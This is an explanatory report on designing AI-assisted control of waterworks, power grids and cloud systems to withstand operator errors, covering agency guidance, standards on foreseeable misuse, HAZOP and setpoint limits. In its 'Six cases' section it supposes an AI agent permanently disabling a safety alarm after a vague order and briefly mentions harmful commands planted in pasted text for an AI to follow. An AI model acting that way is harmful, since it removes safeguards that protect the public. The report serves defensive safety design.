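# Designing AI-controlled infrastructure to tolerate misuse by untrained or careless operators

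## How AI controls infrastructure, and who operates it

Software controls the pumps, valves and breakers in most modern infrastructure, such as power grids and waterworks, and a growing share of that software includes AI. Communication networks and cloud computing are controlled in a similar way. People still give or approve the orders, and some of these people are untrained, hurried or distracted. Designing such a system to tolerate misuse means building it so that predictable mistakes and shortcuts do little harm. Most of the ideas for doing this are older than AI and come from machine safety, chemical plants and computer security. AI makes them more urgent because it lets people command equipment they do not understand and can carry out a bad order before anyone has checked it.

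An operator, for this purpose, is whoever gives orders to the system or approves its actions, whatever their job title or training.

### One pump and one valve

A small waterworks might have a valve that lets in raw water and a pump that adds chlorine. The hardware and software that monitor and control these devices are the plant's operational technology (OT). A sensor downstream measures how much chlorine remains in the water. A programmable logic controller (PLC), a small, rugged computer near the pump, repeatedly compares that measurement with a target value, called the setpoint, and speeds up or slows down the pump to close the gap. Engineers call this a control loop. If the setpoint changes, the loop will push the chlorine level towards the new value, whether or not that value makes sense.

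One layer up, a supervisory control and data acquisition (SCADA) system collects readings from all the plant's controllers, stores them, raises alarms and passes new setpoints down. The operator works through a human-machine interface (HMI), usually a screen showing a drawing of the plant, and can click on a valve to open it or type a number into the box beside a pump to change the chlorine setpoint.

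Engineers commonly sort all this equipment into the levels of the Purdue model, which runs from the devices that touch the water up to the office network. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) published guidance that lists established and potential uses of AI at each level. The US National Security Agency, the FBI and agencies from five other countries helped write it.

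| Purdue level | At the small waterworks | AI uses the agencies list |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Chlorine sensor, dosing pump, inlet valve | None on the device itself; its readings serve as training data |
| 1: local controllers | The PLC that runs the pump | Small pre-trained models that spot anomalies, balance loads or hold a known safe state |
| 2: supervision of one process | SCADA system and operator's screen | Models that detect early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator |
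| 3: supervision of the whole site | Database of past readings | Maintenance predictions and recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Work orders, billing, email | Language models and AI agents for office processes; analysis of exported plant data |

According to the agencies, predictive models typically work at levels 0 to 3, and large language models, which read and write ordinary text, at levels 4 and 5. The Purdue model does not enforce this division, so an assistant on the office network can change how a pump runs if it has permission to write the pump's setpoint.

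### Advice, setpoints and plain-language orders

What a careless operator can do depends a good deal on where the AI stands between the person and the pump.

AI often only advises the people who run infrastructure. For example, a model may predict that a generator will fail within the month, and a person then decides whether to take it out of service. The uses that came to light in New York in September 2026 are also advisory, as described. According to Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, the state's utilities use AI to model outages and electricity use, the New York Power Authority to analyse drone data for managing vegetation, National Grid to look for spare capacity to connect large customers, and Con Edison to look for equipment problems before they affect anyone. Even so, on 17 September the state's Public Service Commission ordered electric, gas and water utilities to submit a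 complete inventory of their AI uses within 60 days. The commission presumably had no such inventory, and its concerns included misconfiguration errors and "functional brittleness".

In a second arrangement, the AI adjusts setpoints or dosing rates itself, without anyone approving each change. The best-documented case is K-water, South Korea's public water company. *K-water AI·DT Water Treatment Plant* (Shin, 2025) lists 43 plants with the system, which covers eight treatment processes. Its controls include inlet valves, chlorine injection and the dose of coagulant, a chemical that makes fine dirt clump and settle. To set the coagulant dose, software sorts the incoming water into one of ten types, such as high turbidity or excessive algae. A statistical model fitted to past operating data then predicts the right injection rate, and the dosing equipment applies it. Algorithms across the plant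 run every one to five minutes. Previously, an operator tested a sample, consulted a reference table and set the dose by hand, and took more than half an hour to respond to a sudden change in the water.

The models Shin names are fairly conventional machine-learning models, such as random forests, and none is a language model. Outside visitors to the Hwaseong plant describe its operation much as K-water does. The Tokyo Metropolitan Government recorded that human involvement in chemical dosing there is minimal, and that 25 employees work two shifts in teams of four. The American Water Works Association (AWWA), whose leaders also visited, reported that AI runs the major treatment processes. Busan Metropolitan City plans to complete a move to autonomous operation at its own waterworks in 2029.

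The "zero human error" promised in Shin's slides can apply at most to individual doses, because people still choose the targets, clean the sensors and decide when to switch the system off. Mistakes in those tasks are rarer, but each one lasts longer. A single plant can also use AI both to advise operators and to control equipment directly. According to K-water's *AI Water Treatment Plant*, the company's energy software "suggests" operating plans for equipment that uses a lot of power, while other software at the same plant doses the water.

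The third arrangement is the AI agent, software in which an AI model chooses actions and carries them out by calling tools. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes how tools let a language model query databases, run calculations and call the programming interfaces of other software. At a waterworks, the operator would type a sentence, the model would turn it into a structured command with a device, a value and a unit, and the SCADA system would pass that command to the controller. The controller would receive an ordinary setpoint change, with no record of the sentence the operator typed.

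There is little public evidence that utilities let agents send commands to live equipment. Most of the uses that Nosrati and colleagues survey come earlier, in designing controllers and writing simulation code, and they present language models as an aid to engineers, not a replacement. Power plants also seem cautious, or at least their suppliers recommend caution. *Trusted Control Is the Foundation for AI in Power Generation* (Larson, 2026) reports the view of Mark Robens of Siemens Energy that AI in power plants depends on trusted control, cybersecurity and connected data. Siemens Energy supplies control systems, so it has a commercial interest in this view. Cloud computing has the fewest technical obstacles to agents. Engineers already control its servers, storage and network routes by sending text commands to programming interfaces, so an agent with someone's login rights can do the same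 without new wiring.

### The people at the controls

More than 97% of the 156,000 public water systems in the United States are small, serving 10,000 people or fewer, according to EPA's *Learn about Capacity Development*. That count includes campgrounds and petrol stations with their own supply. The Congressional Research Service's *Small Water Systems* reports that small systems still make up over 91% of the nearly 50,000 that serve the same homes all year round.

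The people who run these systems are trained, but they lack time and support. Federal rules, reproduced in J. J. Keller Compliance Network's *General requirements*, require systems of this kind that treat their water with a disinfectant to employ qualified operators from a state register, and the licensing tests require working knowledge of chemistry. One operator in the Mississippi Delta covers four separate water districts, according to Investigate Midwest's *With billions on the table for water infrastructure* (2023), and pay in many small communities is about the same as at the local McDonald's. The Driller's *Study*, a trade-press summary of older research, lists part-time work, poor pay and high turnover among many small-system staff, but gives no figure. Experienced operators, who can tell at a glance that a number is wrong, are also leaving. The US Environmental Protection Agency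 (EPA) estimates that about a third of the water workforce is nearing retirement age, as The Driller's *Another Shortage Affecting America's Water* reports.

So an "untrained" operator will often be someone who knows water systems well but has not been trained on the new software. Cybersecurity Dive notes that many water utilities also have no dedicated security staff, which makes it less likely that anyone will push back when executives rush to adopt AI.

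Cloud engineers, by contrast, know their tools well, but their jobs often come with broad access rights, and one hurried command can delete a database or misdirect traffic for many customers at once. Such mistakes can do more harm because a few companies dominate the industry. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026), a paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, points to several large outages as proof that relying so heavily on these companies is risky.

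Plain-language assistants create a newer group of operators who command equipment they don't know, sometimes without realising that they are commanding anything. To change a value on an HMI, a person has to find the right screen, where the box for the new value usually sits next to the old value and its unit. They learn something about the equipment each time. A person who types a request to an assistant skips these steps and misses that information. A clerk who has used the assistant for months to look up readings may not know that the same text box can also change settings.

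### What the cyber agencies advise

CISA and its partners write that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions for OT environments", because they can hallucinate, meaning that they produce a plausible but false answer or reading. The agencies use "safety" to mean only physical safety, which makes the rule harder to apply. At a waterworks, changing chlorine from 1.4 to 1.5 milligrams per litre would not be considered a safety decision, but changing it to 15 would, and both changes are sent as the same kind of command through the same tool. Something other than the language model has to tell them apart, and the agencies recommend setting safe operating bounds for OT devices.

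The agencies also want a human in the loop, a person who takes part in the decision before the AI acts on the equipment. They advise owners to "limit" active control by AI without a person involved. Where an AI does change control logic, they ask for points at which a threshold, a second sensor or a change of state brings someone in. This is softer than Cybersecurity Dive's summary, which described the aim as ensuring that a model can never take a potentially dangerous action without human oversight. The agencies warn that trouble can escalate before operators become aware of it. K-water's dosing would be at the limit of what their wording permits, and South Korea's agencies did not help write the guidance.

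The advice to keep a human in the loop relies on that person to notice errors. When the operator is careless, the person meant to catch the error is the one who made it. The system therefore needs other safeguards as well, though this is no reason to remove people from the loop.

Heavy reliance on AI also weakens the manual skills that staff need when it fails, and the agencies expect some operators to misread its outputs and take the wrong action. They recommend training, written procedures, and practice at checking the AI against other evidence, such as a voltage reading or the sound and feel of a machine. They also ask for a way to return to conventional automation or manual control. An operator who covers four districts will struggle to find time for any of these measures.

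Writing a year later, Pendleton and colleagues mainly argue that critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone is learning to safeguard it, and that the gap will be much harder to close afterwards. They expect AI gradually to displace human labour, leaving fewer people able to step in or reverse course. They cite as a precedent the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with the resulting cyber threats ever since. They therefore call for building in resilience now, before changes become impractical or too expensive. The precedent concerns attackers, but it applies reasonably well to mistakes, since a limit or an approval step costs far less to include in the original design than to add to a plant already running without one.

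### An order for too much chlorine

This report tests each safeguard against one invented case. A part-time operator at a small waterworks wants the residual chlorine, the amount that remains in the water after treatment, at 1.5 milligrams per litre (mg/L). On her way to another site, she messages the plant's AI assistant, which has permission to change setpoints, but she leaves out the decimal point and types "set residual chlorine to 15". If nothing stops the change, the assistant writes 15 to the SCADA system, the controller calculates a shortfall of 13.5 mg/L, and the dosing pump speeds up to its maximum, even though every component is working correctly.

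The US EPA's *National Primary Drinking Water Regulations* limit chlorine in drinking water to 4.0 mg/L and list eye and nose irritation and stomach discomfort as the effects of long-term exposure above that level. A few hours at 15 mg/L would therefore probably be a nasty incident but not a mass poisoning.

That limit can fail as an alarm because it applies to an annual average. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2007), a waterworks complies if the running annual average of its monthly averages stays at or below 4.0 mg/L. A plant that averages 1.5 mg/L for ten months and 15 mg/L for two has an annual average of (10 × 1.5 + 2 × 15) / 12 = 3.75 mg/L, which is legal. The rules also let operators exceed the limit temporarily when public health requires it. To stop the mistaken order, a designer has to choose a limit that applies from minute to minute and provide a way to override it in a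 real emergency.

Something like this may already have happened without AI. In February 2021, at the water plant in Oldsmar, Florida, the setting for sodium hydroxide (lye) jumped from about 100 parts per million to 11,100. An operator noticed and quickly reversed it, and news media around the world reported a cyberattack. Two years later, the former city manager called the episode a "non-event" that began with a user's error (Route Fifty, *Florida city water cyber incident allegedly caused by employee error*, 2023), and WUSF, a public radio station, concluded that the intrusion apparently never took place (2023). For two years the public could not tell whether the change was a mistake or an attack, and a dosing pump receives even less information that could distinguish the two.

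## What counts as foreseeable misuse

The argument over Oldsmar was about intent, but a designer has to decide before any incident which human behaviour the system must withstand. Safety engineers use the term "foreseeable misuse" for use that the designer did not intend but could predict from ordinary human behaviour. It includes most of what untrained and careless operators do but excludes sabotage, though standards differ on exactly where the boundary lies.

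### Three definitions

The usual definition comes from ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which is written for the committees that draft international safety standards. It defines reasonably foreseeable misuse as use "in a way not intended by the supplier" that "can result from readily predictable human behaviour". Guide 51 acknowledges that many suppliers will feel their customers are using the product wrongly, but says designers should still plan for known behaviour.

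*Safety of machinery* (ISO 12100, 2010), the general standard for machine builders, repeats this definition almost word for word. The definition in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*) departs from it further.

| Text | Whose intention counts | What fixes the intended use | What can produce the misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guide 51 (ISO/IEC) | The supplier's | Information that comes with the product or, failing that, the way people generally use it | Readily predictable human behaviour |
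| ISO 12100 (ISO) | The designer's | The instructions | Readily predictable human behaviour |
| AI Act (European Commission) | The provider's | Instructions, sales and promotional material, technical documentation | Reasonably foreseeable human behaviour, or interaction with other systems, including other AI systems |

The biggest difference is that the AI Act's definition mentions other systems. Suppose an office spreadsheet stores the chlorine target as "1,5", with the decimal comma usual in much of Europe, and passes it to the plant's assistant. A program that treats commas as thousands separators will read 15, even though nobody mistyped anything. Under the older wording, a supplier could argue that no human behaviour caused the error. That argument is weak, because someone connected the two programs and people often connect programs, but the AI Act's wording rules it out. The Act's duties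 for the high-risk systems in its Annex III don't start until 2 December 2027, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, but designers can adopt the broader definition now.

Sales material also affects what counts as misuse. If a provider promises in a brochure that staff can tell the plant what they need in their own words, a vague order from a clerk is arguably part of the intended purpose, in which case the provider can no longer call it misuse. In the Act, "operators" means the companies and public bodies that provide, import or deploy an AI system, not the person typing the order.

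### Untrained and careless operators fail differently

The psychologist James Reason sorted human failures by what the person was trying to do, and HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, uses much the same categories. A slip is an action that doesn't go as planned, such as pressing the wrong button. A lapse is a forgotten step. A mistake is a wrong plan carried out correctly. A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule, usually well meant and rarely malicious.

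The chlorine order could go wrong in any of these ways. Leaving out the decimal point is a slip, and forgetting to look at the chlorine reading afterwards is a lapse. An operator who types 15 because she believes 15 mg/L is a normal level has made a mistake. Borrowing a colleague's login because her own can't change setpoints is a violation.

An untrained operator lacks the knowledge to get the order right, while a careless one has the knowledge and doesn't apply it. The careless kind includes people who are not paying attention and people who take shortcuts. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2025), a draft revision of ISO 12100, lists these behaviours separately. Its examples of what designers should expect include carelessness, taking the "path of least resistance", pressure to keep the machine running, and untrained operators who accidentally disable a safety function. (The draft failed a vote,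 as CEN-CENELEC's *Revision of EN ISO 12100 ‘Safety of Machinery’ Reaches Critical Stage* reports, and DIN's *Safety of machinery* (2026) lists a new one from July 2026.)

A safeguard that stops one of these operators can be useless against the other. Suppose the assistant replies, "Change residual chlorine from 1.5 to 15 mg/L?" An operator who left out the decimal point has a fair chance of noticing, but one who thinks 15 is normal will read the question carefully and say yes. A chemistry course would help only the second operator, because the first already knows the chemistry and made the error by typing in a hurry. HSE likewise says that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses but is the key to avoiding mistakes. Shortcuts need a different remedy, and HSE's *Topic area 3* recommends finding out why people take them.

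*Reducing Errors and Non-Compliances*, from the Irish regulator HSA, matches remedies to failures in more detail. For slips and lapses, it lists standardised controls, independent cross-checks of critical tasks and enough time to finish, and for mistakes, drills, flowcharts and procedures for unusual events. For violations, it recommends removing reasons to cut corners, such as unnecessary rules and unrealistic workloads.

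Managers can easily take a mistake for a violation, and HSE warns that this often happens when poor training caused the mistake. HPOG, an oil and gas industry group, describes a tanker driver who expects to load 4,500 litres and sees the flow stop at 3,400. He realises that the overfill protection has tripped, but because he checked the compartments beforehand, he suspects a faulty probe and may override the protection without checking further. From the control room that would look reckless, but he has misdiagnosed the problem.

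Even after an error, it is often impossible to tell whether the operator was careless or untrained. A user who enters a laboratory value in the wrong unit may have failed to look, or may not have known that the units differ. According to the Johner Institute, a consultancy for medical-device makers, a leading standard in that field dropped its detailed classes of error in 2015, partly because people could not agree on how to apply them. Designers don't need to classify individual operators, though. Both kinds will use the plant, so it needs protection against both, and some measures, such as a hard upper limit on the setpoint, work whatever the operator was thinking.

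### Relying on automation too much or too little

Researchers who study automation use "misuse" more narrowly. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse. Use is the operator's choice to switch automation on or off. Misuse means relying on it too much, so that people stop monitoring it or let it bias their decisions. Disuse means neglecting it. Designers and managers commit abuse when they automate a function without proper regard for how it will affect the people who work with it.

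*Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of operators relying on automation too much and too little. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship Royal Majesty failed, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits of automation.

Parasuraman and Riley trace much disuse of automation to false alarms, which often arise because designers overlook how rare the real event is. Suppose one check in 10,000 coincides with a real chlorine overdose, and an alarm catches 99% of overdoses but also sounds in 1% of all other checks. In a million checks, it will sound for 99 real overdoses and give about 10,000 false alarms. Only about one alarm in a hundred is genuine, so it is predictable that an operator would learn to ignore them.

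Both too much reliance and too little therefore count as foreseeable misuse in ISO's sense. The category of abuse is useful because it assigns some of the blame to whoever chose the alarm threshold or gave one person hundreds of approvals to read in a shift, rather than leaving it all with the operator.

### Deliberate acts and bad faith

Medical-device engineers draw the boundary differently. IEC's *Medical devices* (2020), the standard IEC 62366-1, defines normal use to include both correct use and use errors. According to MedDeviceGuide, a use error is something the user does or fails to do that leads to a result the manufacturer did not intend or the user did not expect. Use is abnormal only if it is deliberate, violates normal use, and is beyond any further reasonable control through the user interface. IEC's examples are sabotage, reckless use and deliberate disregard of safety information.

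Under the condition about control, whether an act counts as abnormal depends on what the designer could have done to prevent it. If a better screen would have prevented the act at reasonable cost, the manufacturer can't classify it as abnormal. The Johner Institute doesn't understand why the committee included this condition, but it seems sensible for infrastructure.

Deliberate misuse can still be foreseeable. The Johner Institute's example of abnormal use is a hospital technician who disables a ventilator's alarms because they distract people. IEC 62366-1 does not require the manufacturer to address this behaviour. ISO 14971, the risk-management standard for medical devices, does if the behaviour is predictable, because it covers both intentional and unintentional misuse. American practice is closer to this wider view. According to Medtec China, the US Food and Drug Administration reserves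 the term "abnormal use" for abuse and sabotage. The wider view also suits waterworks and power grids better, because their staff often take well-meant shortcuts.

*Basic elements for a common understanding of use conditions in standards* (2021), which the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC approved, limits foreseeable misuse to misuse in good faith. The misuse may be deliberate, but the user does not intend to do anything unlawful. The document defines misuse in bad faith as "abuse", which designers may ignore except in fields such as security. ISO's 2025 draft excludes all illegal misuse from the risk assessment but requires designers to consider cyber threats that could affect safety.

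### Six cases

The missing decimal point in the chlorine order is a simple case of foreseeable misuse. The operator used the assistant for its proper purpose and got only the number wrong, so IEC would call it a use error within normal use. It also fits ISO's definition, because no designer intended a chlorine setpoint of 15 and people often drop decimal points.

The next case is harder. An operator types "clear that alarm" while an alarm is sounding, and the AI agent, which has permission to configure alarms, permanently disables it. Unlike the ventilator technician, who knew he was switching the alarms off, she only wanted to stop the noise. Anyone who has worked in a control room would predict such a vague order, and the result matches ISO's example of an inexperienced operator who inadvertently disables a safety function. This is therefore foreseeable misuse of the alarm system. But it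 looks more like a malfunction of the agent, which is meant to understand ordinary requests, so the provider should not be able to blame the operator's phrasing.

Sharing one login across a whole shift is a deliberate violation, but it is still foreseeable misuse, because signing in and out takes time and people share passwords to get on with the job. The standards' references to law are a problem here. If a regulation requires individual logins, ISO's 2025 draft could be read as excluding the practice, which would excuse designers from dealing with one of the most predictable shortcuts. A test of good faith is better because it would count the practice as foreseeable misuse when operators are only trying to get their work done. The practice also doesn't meet IEC's conditions for abnormal use if a quicker sign-in would have prevented it.

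An operator who approves everything the AI proposes is relying on it too much, which is misuse in both Parasuraman and Riley's sense and ISO's. This case is unusual because no single approval is wrong in itself. Most of the proposals are probably fine, and the misuse shows only in the pattern, such as 200 approvals in a row at two seconds each. Remedies for approval without reading belong with confirmation steps.

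Suppose an operator finds a vendor's instructions online and pastes them into the assistant to follow. The instructions are to run the dosing pump at 50% of capacity, but they are for a model that delivers at most 2 litres an hour, and the plant's pump delivers up to 6. The plant therefore gets 3 litres an hour instead of 1. The operator has mistakenly applied a good rule to the wrong equipment, which is clearly foreseeable because model numbers look alike and manuals circulate freely. The case is also close to a deliberate attack. If someone had planted harmful commands in the text for the AI to find, that person would be malicious, but the operator who pasted it would still be acting in good faith.

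Finally, a resentful employee sets the chlorine to 15 on purpose. This is not foreseeable misuse, because he acts in bad faith, even though a large employer can be fairly sure of having a resentful employee sooner or later. Guide 51's definition mentions predictability and not intent, so read literally it might cover his act, but the good-faith test of CEN and CENELEC excludes it. A limit on the setpoint would stop his command as surely as the careless operator's, but he will then look for a way around the limit, whereas she will see her error.

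### What plain-language control adds

Typed or spoken orders make several kinds of misuse more likely, because the operator no longer has to click on a device or fill in a number. The most obvious is giving a vague order, such as "Bring the chlorine up a bit." The AI then has to choose the amount, and the operator may never learn what it chose.

Operators can also leave unclear what an order refers to. An operator who has been asking the AI about pump 2 walks over to pump 3, sees a leak and types "stop it". The AI will reasonably stop pump 2. Phrases such as "the north one", "same as yesterday" and "put it back to normal" carry the same risk because they depend on knowledge that the operator and the AI may not share.

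Foreseeable misuse also includes confident orders from people who do not know the plant. "Flush the north main tonight" reads the same whether it comes from an engineer or from a clerk passing on part of a conversation. ISO's 2025 draft mentions administration staff as bystanders, people near the machine who have little awareness of its specific hazards. If they can type instructions to the system, they become untrained operators, however competent they are at their own jobs.

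Testing is also harder. CISA and ASD's ACSC note that engineers usually build some randomness into large language models, so the same input does not always give the same output. An assistant that interprets "clear that alarm" correctly on Monday may therefore get it wrong on Thursday. Designers cannot list every sentence an operator might type, but they can systematically check the commands an agent can send to the plant for problems. That list is much shorter because each command names a device, an action and perhaps a value.

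### Finding misuses in advance

The natural place to start is task analysis, in which designers write down each step of a job and ask what a hurried or ignorant person might do at that point. For the chlorine change, the operator reads the current level, decides on a target, sends the order and later checks the result. She might read an old value, choose a target in the wrong unit, drop the decimal point or forget to check the result. ISO's 2025 draft requires designers to cover routine operation and also tasks such as cleaning, fault-finding and restarting after an unplanned stop, in which people improvise most.

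Incident records give designers real errors to work from. *Classification of Human Failure in Chemical Plants* counts 41 of 55 chemical accidents in South Korea between 2010 and 2017 as involving human failure. The Johner Institute suggests that manufacturers should treat any action that has already happened as reasonably foreseeable. Actions that have not yet happened can be foreseeable too. ISO warns that a lack of accidents is no evidence of low risk, and this is especially true of AI agents, which have hardly any operating history at waterworks.

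Trials with novices can help designers identify some foreseeable misuse. A designer can connect the assistant to a simulated plant, give clerks and new operators ordinary tasks, and record the words they use. Even a handful of participants will probably produce phrases that no engineer would have thought of. Small trials are likely to miss rare errors, though. If a misuse occurs in 1% of sessions, a trial of 20 sessions has only about an 18% chance of revealing it (1 − 0.99²⁰).

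A hazard and operability study (HAZOP) depends less on luck. *ISO 12100*, a guide by the software vendor SafetyCulture, lists it among the techniques for finding hazards in machinery, though it is best known for its use in chemical plants. A team states what each part of the process should do, then combines that with a fixed set of guidewords, such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "other than". For every combination that makes sense, the team asks what could cause the deviation, what would follow and what safeguards already exist.

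Applying the guideword "more" to the intention "hold residual chlorine at 1.5 mg/L" gives the deviation: a setpoint higher than anyone wanted. A dropped decimal point or the spreadsheet's comma could cause it. Someone might also confuse the residual with the dose, the amount of chlorine added, which is higher because impurities use some of it up. Two people on a shared login might each ask for "a bit more" without knowing about the other's request.

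The team next works out what the pump would do with the setpoint at 15. It would run at its maximum until the sensor reported 15. But if the sensor's scale ends at 5 mg/L, it would never report 15, and the pump would keep running at its maximum even after the real level had passed the mistaken target. This hazard is worse than the typing error itself, and it shows, without any chemistry, that no setpoint should lie outside the range of the corresponding sensor.

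The team then asks what would stop the overdose today. If it is a high-chlorine alarm on the control room screen, no one will hear it, because the operator is already driving to her next site.

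## Why design comes before warnings and training

When a HAZOP team finds that a typing error could give a town a chemical overdose, it can set an upper limit in the controller, send the alarm to the operator's phone, display a warning on the screen or train the operator in chemistry. Safety engineers have a settled order of preference among such measures, and European law has largely adopted it. The order is based on an argument about who can prevent an error most easily.

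### The three steps

Under ISO 12100, machine designers reduce risk in three steps. First, they change the design to remove or reduce the hazard. Second, they reduce the remaining danger with guards, which keep a person or a command away from a hazard, and interlocks, which make an action impossible unless a stated condition holds. Third, they inform users about any risk that still remains, through warnings, signals and the manual. They may not use a warning in place of a practicable design change or guard. Training is the employer's job, although the manual should state what training the machine requires.

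Suppose the waterworks treats 50,000 litres an hour. A dose of 4 mg/L takes 200 grams of chlorine an hour, so a pump that can deliver no more than 200 grams an hour cannot raise the level above 4 mg/L, whatever anyone types. But if the flow falls to 25,000 litres an hour at night, the same pump could reach 8 mg/L. The designer therefore programs the controller to reject any setpoint above 3 mg/L. A label reading "normal range 1 to 2 mg/L" comes last, and it would not help an operator who types her order into a phone and never sees the label.

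The EU's AI Act sets a similar order of measures for high-risk systems, the category with the strictest duties short of a ban. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 9*, the provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". Where appropriate, it must control the risks it cannot eliminate. The provider must also give information and, where appropriate, training to deployers, the organisations that use the system.

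VDE, a German association of electrical engineers, says that Article 9 sets no priority among these measures and that the strict order appears only in a standard, EN 18228. This is only partly right, because the article reserves control measures for risks that design cannot eliminate, which amounts to an order. It attaches no such condition to information and training. The standard would extend that order to information and training, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, lists only one harmonised standard for high-risk AI as published, and it concerns quality management.

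Providers must also consider the knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer, and the setting in which people will probably use the system. A company that sells its assistant to small waterworks therefore has to design for one person covering four districts, rather than a control room with two engineers on every shift.

The drafting is less clear on misuse. Providers must evaluate the risks of foreseeable misuse, but one paragraph limits the protective measures to risks that arise in intended use, while a later one covers every risk the provider has identified and evaluated. The wider reading makes more sense, because evaluating a risk and then ignoring it would serve little purpose.

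### The argument and its evidence

The case for putting design first runs as follows:

1. Some operators will make errors however well anyone trains them.
2. The designer can predict many of these errors.
3. The designer can often prevent them more cheaply and reliably than each operator can.
4. Therefore the designer should act first.

The argument's three factual claims cannot establish a duty on their own. It also needs the premise that whoever can prevent a harm most cheaply should do so. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi defended a version of this premise in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), as a way to decide who should pay for accidents. Anyone who thinks responsibility should depend on who is to blame will object to it.

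Well-trained people still make errors. HEART, a method for estimating human error that the engineer J. C. Williams published in 1986, gives an error probability of 0.0004 per task for highly trained, motivated people who do a familiar job and have time to correct themselves. For a routine job done quickly and with little skill, it gives 0.02. If operators send 50 orders a day, or 18,250 a year, they would make about 7 errors a year at the lower rate and 365 at the higher. These figures are rough, but even if the lower rate is ten times too high, the site can expect an error every year or two. People do worse in emergencies because stress, information overload and cognitive bias degrade their decisions, as *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) points out.

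Many errors are also predictable, at least in kind. Hospitals have known about misplaced decimal points for decades. Since 2004, the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, has barred staff from writing "1.0 mg" or ".5 mg" in medication orders, because a reader who misses the decimal point may give ten times the dose. The designer of a chlorine assistant can plan for the same error before it causes an accident. It is much harder to predict how a language model will interpret an order that nobody has tried before.

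Designing out a mistake also usually costs less than training operators to avoid it. Suppose a vendor sells the same controller to 500 small waterworks with three operators each. Writing and testing an upper limit might take a week. A one-day course for every operator would take 1,500 working days, and the waterworks would have to keep repeating it because of high staff turnover.

There is less evidence on reliability. *A systematic review of the effectiveness of occupational health and safety training* (Robson et al., 2012) found strong evidence that training changes how people behave at work but insufficient evidence that it reduces injuries. *Safety interventions for the prevention of accidents at work* (Dyreborg et al., 2022) found that programmes combining several measures had moderate to strong effects, particularly when they included engineering controls. Neither review covers software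 that limits an AI agent, so the comparison is indirect.

The designer's main weakness is a lack of local knowledge. A vendor can't know that one plant's source water needs twice the usual chlorine every summer. It makes sense for the vendor to build the limit and the plant's engineer to choose its value, and both count as designers for this purpose.

### Carelessness and lost skill

Safeguards might make operators careless. Researchers use the term "risk compensation" for people taking more risks when they feel safer, which offsets some of the benefit. The economist W. Kip Viscusi argued for this effect in *The Lulling Effect* (1984), a study of the child-resistant caps that American law required on aspirin. He found no sign that the caps had reduced aspirin poisonings, and poisonings from other painkillers had risen. He attributed this to parents leaving awkward caps off and becoming less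 careful about where they kept medicines.

Gregory Rodgers later examined two decades of deaths from prescription medicines in *The safety effects of child-resistant packaging for oral prescription drugs* (1996). He estimated that the caps cut the death rate among children under five by up to 45%. The two studies cover different drugs and outcomes, so both may be right. Parents may well have become less careful, but the caps still seem to have saved lives.

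James Hedlund's review *Risky business* (2000) suggests that people compensate more for a safety measure if they notice it, if it affects them, if they gain from riskier behaviour and if they are free to change what they do. An operator notices a limit in the chlorine controller only when she hits it, so it should not change her habits much, but a banner announcing that an AI safety check is active probably would. She would be wrong to rely on either to catch small errors, since a limit of 3 mg/L blocks an entry of 15 but allows 2.5 typed by mistake for 1.5.

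The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a more serious problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the operator with the rest, which includes watching the automation and taking over when it fails. But people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens, and they lose skills they don't practise. When they have to take over, the situation is likely to be unusual. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, in which people rarely intervene, may need the greatest investment in training.

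Later experiments partly support her. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and varied how much automation they could use. The pilots' hand-flying skills were rusty but mostly intact. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display. An operator at an automated waterworks may likewise remember how to open the valve but no longer know how to calculate the dose.

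This is a stronger objection to giving the operator's work to an AI than to limiting what she can order. With an upper limit on the setpoint, she still reads the level and chooses the target. Software that chooses the dose every few minutes, as K-water's does, removes the daily practice. A plant that automates that much needs to train people for their remaining tasks. Sharma and Pursiainen also call for simulation-based training and exercises, and argue that neither full automation nor a simple human override is enough. They base this on earlier research and ran no trial.

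### How far the designer's duty goes

Operators will always find new ways to misuse a system, but the designer doesn't have to foresee them all, because a limit on the setpoint blocks an out-of-range order whatever led to it. The legal duty is also limited. Article 9 of the EU AI Act covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and the provider may stop reducing them once the remaining risk is acceptable, though there is plenty of room to argue about what counts as acceptable.

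Designing a system to protect against an error does not excuse the person who makes it. A surgeon is still responsible for a swab left inside a patient, even though nurses count the swabs. Some people object to such protections because they think professionals should answer for their own acts. Companies also tend to hold users responsible when something breaks, as Amazon did when it attributed a cloud outage involving an AI agent to user error. But blame does little to prevent slips such as a dropped decimal point, because nobody makes them on purpose. It has more effect on shortcuts, which people choose to take.

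The objection about availability is stronger, because a safeguard can stop something that should keep running. On a power grid, for example, disconnecting equipment is not always the cautious choice. In August 2003 a protective relay disconnected the Sammis-Star power line in Ohio. The US-Canada task force that investigated found that heavy current and low voltage had triggered the relay, with no short circuit on the line. The loss of the line set off a cascade of failures that left about 50 million people without power.

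Wrongful refusals would do much less harm at the waterworks. If a limit wrongly refuses one order in 1,000, a site with 18,250 orders a year will have about 18 wrongful refusals. At ten minutes each, they would cause three hours of delay a year, which is a small disruption to accept for preventing an overdose. Grid operators who have seconds to act might find the same error rate intolerable. A designer there should choose safeguards that wrongly refuse fewer orders, and provide an authorised way to override them, before relying on the operator's care.

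### European law in December 2026

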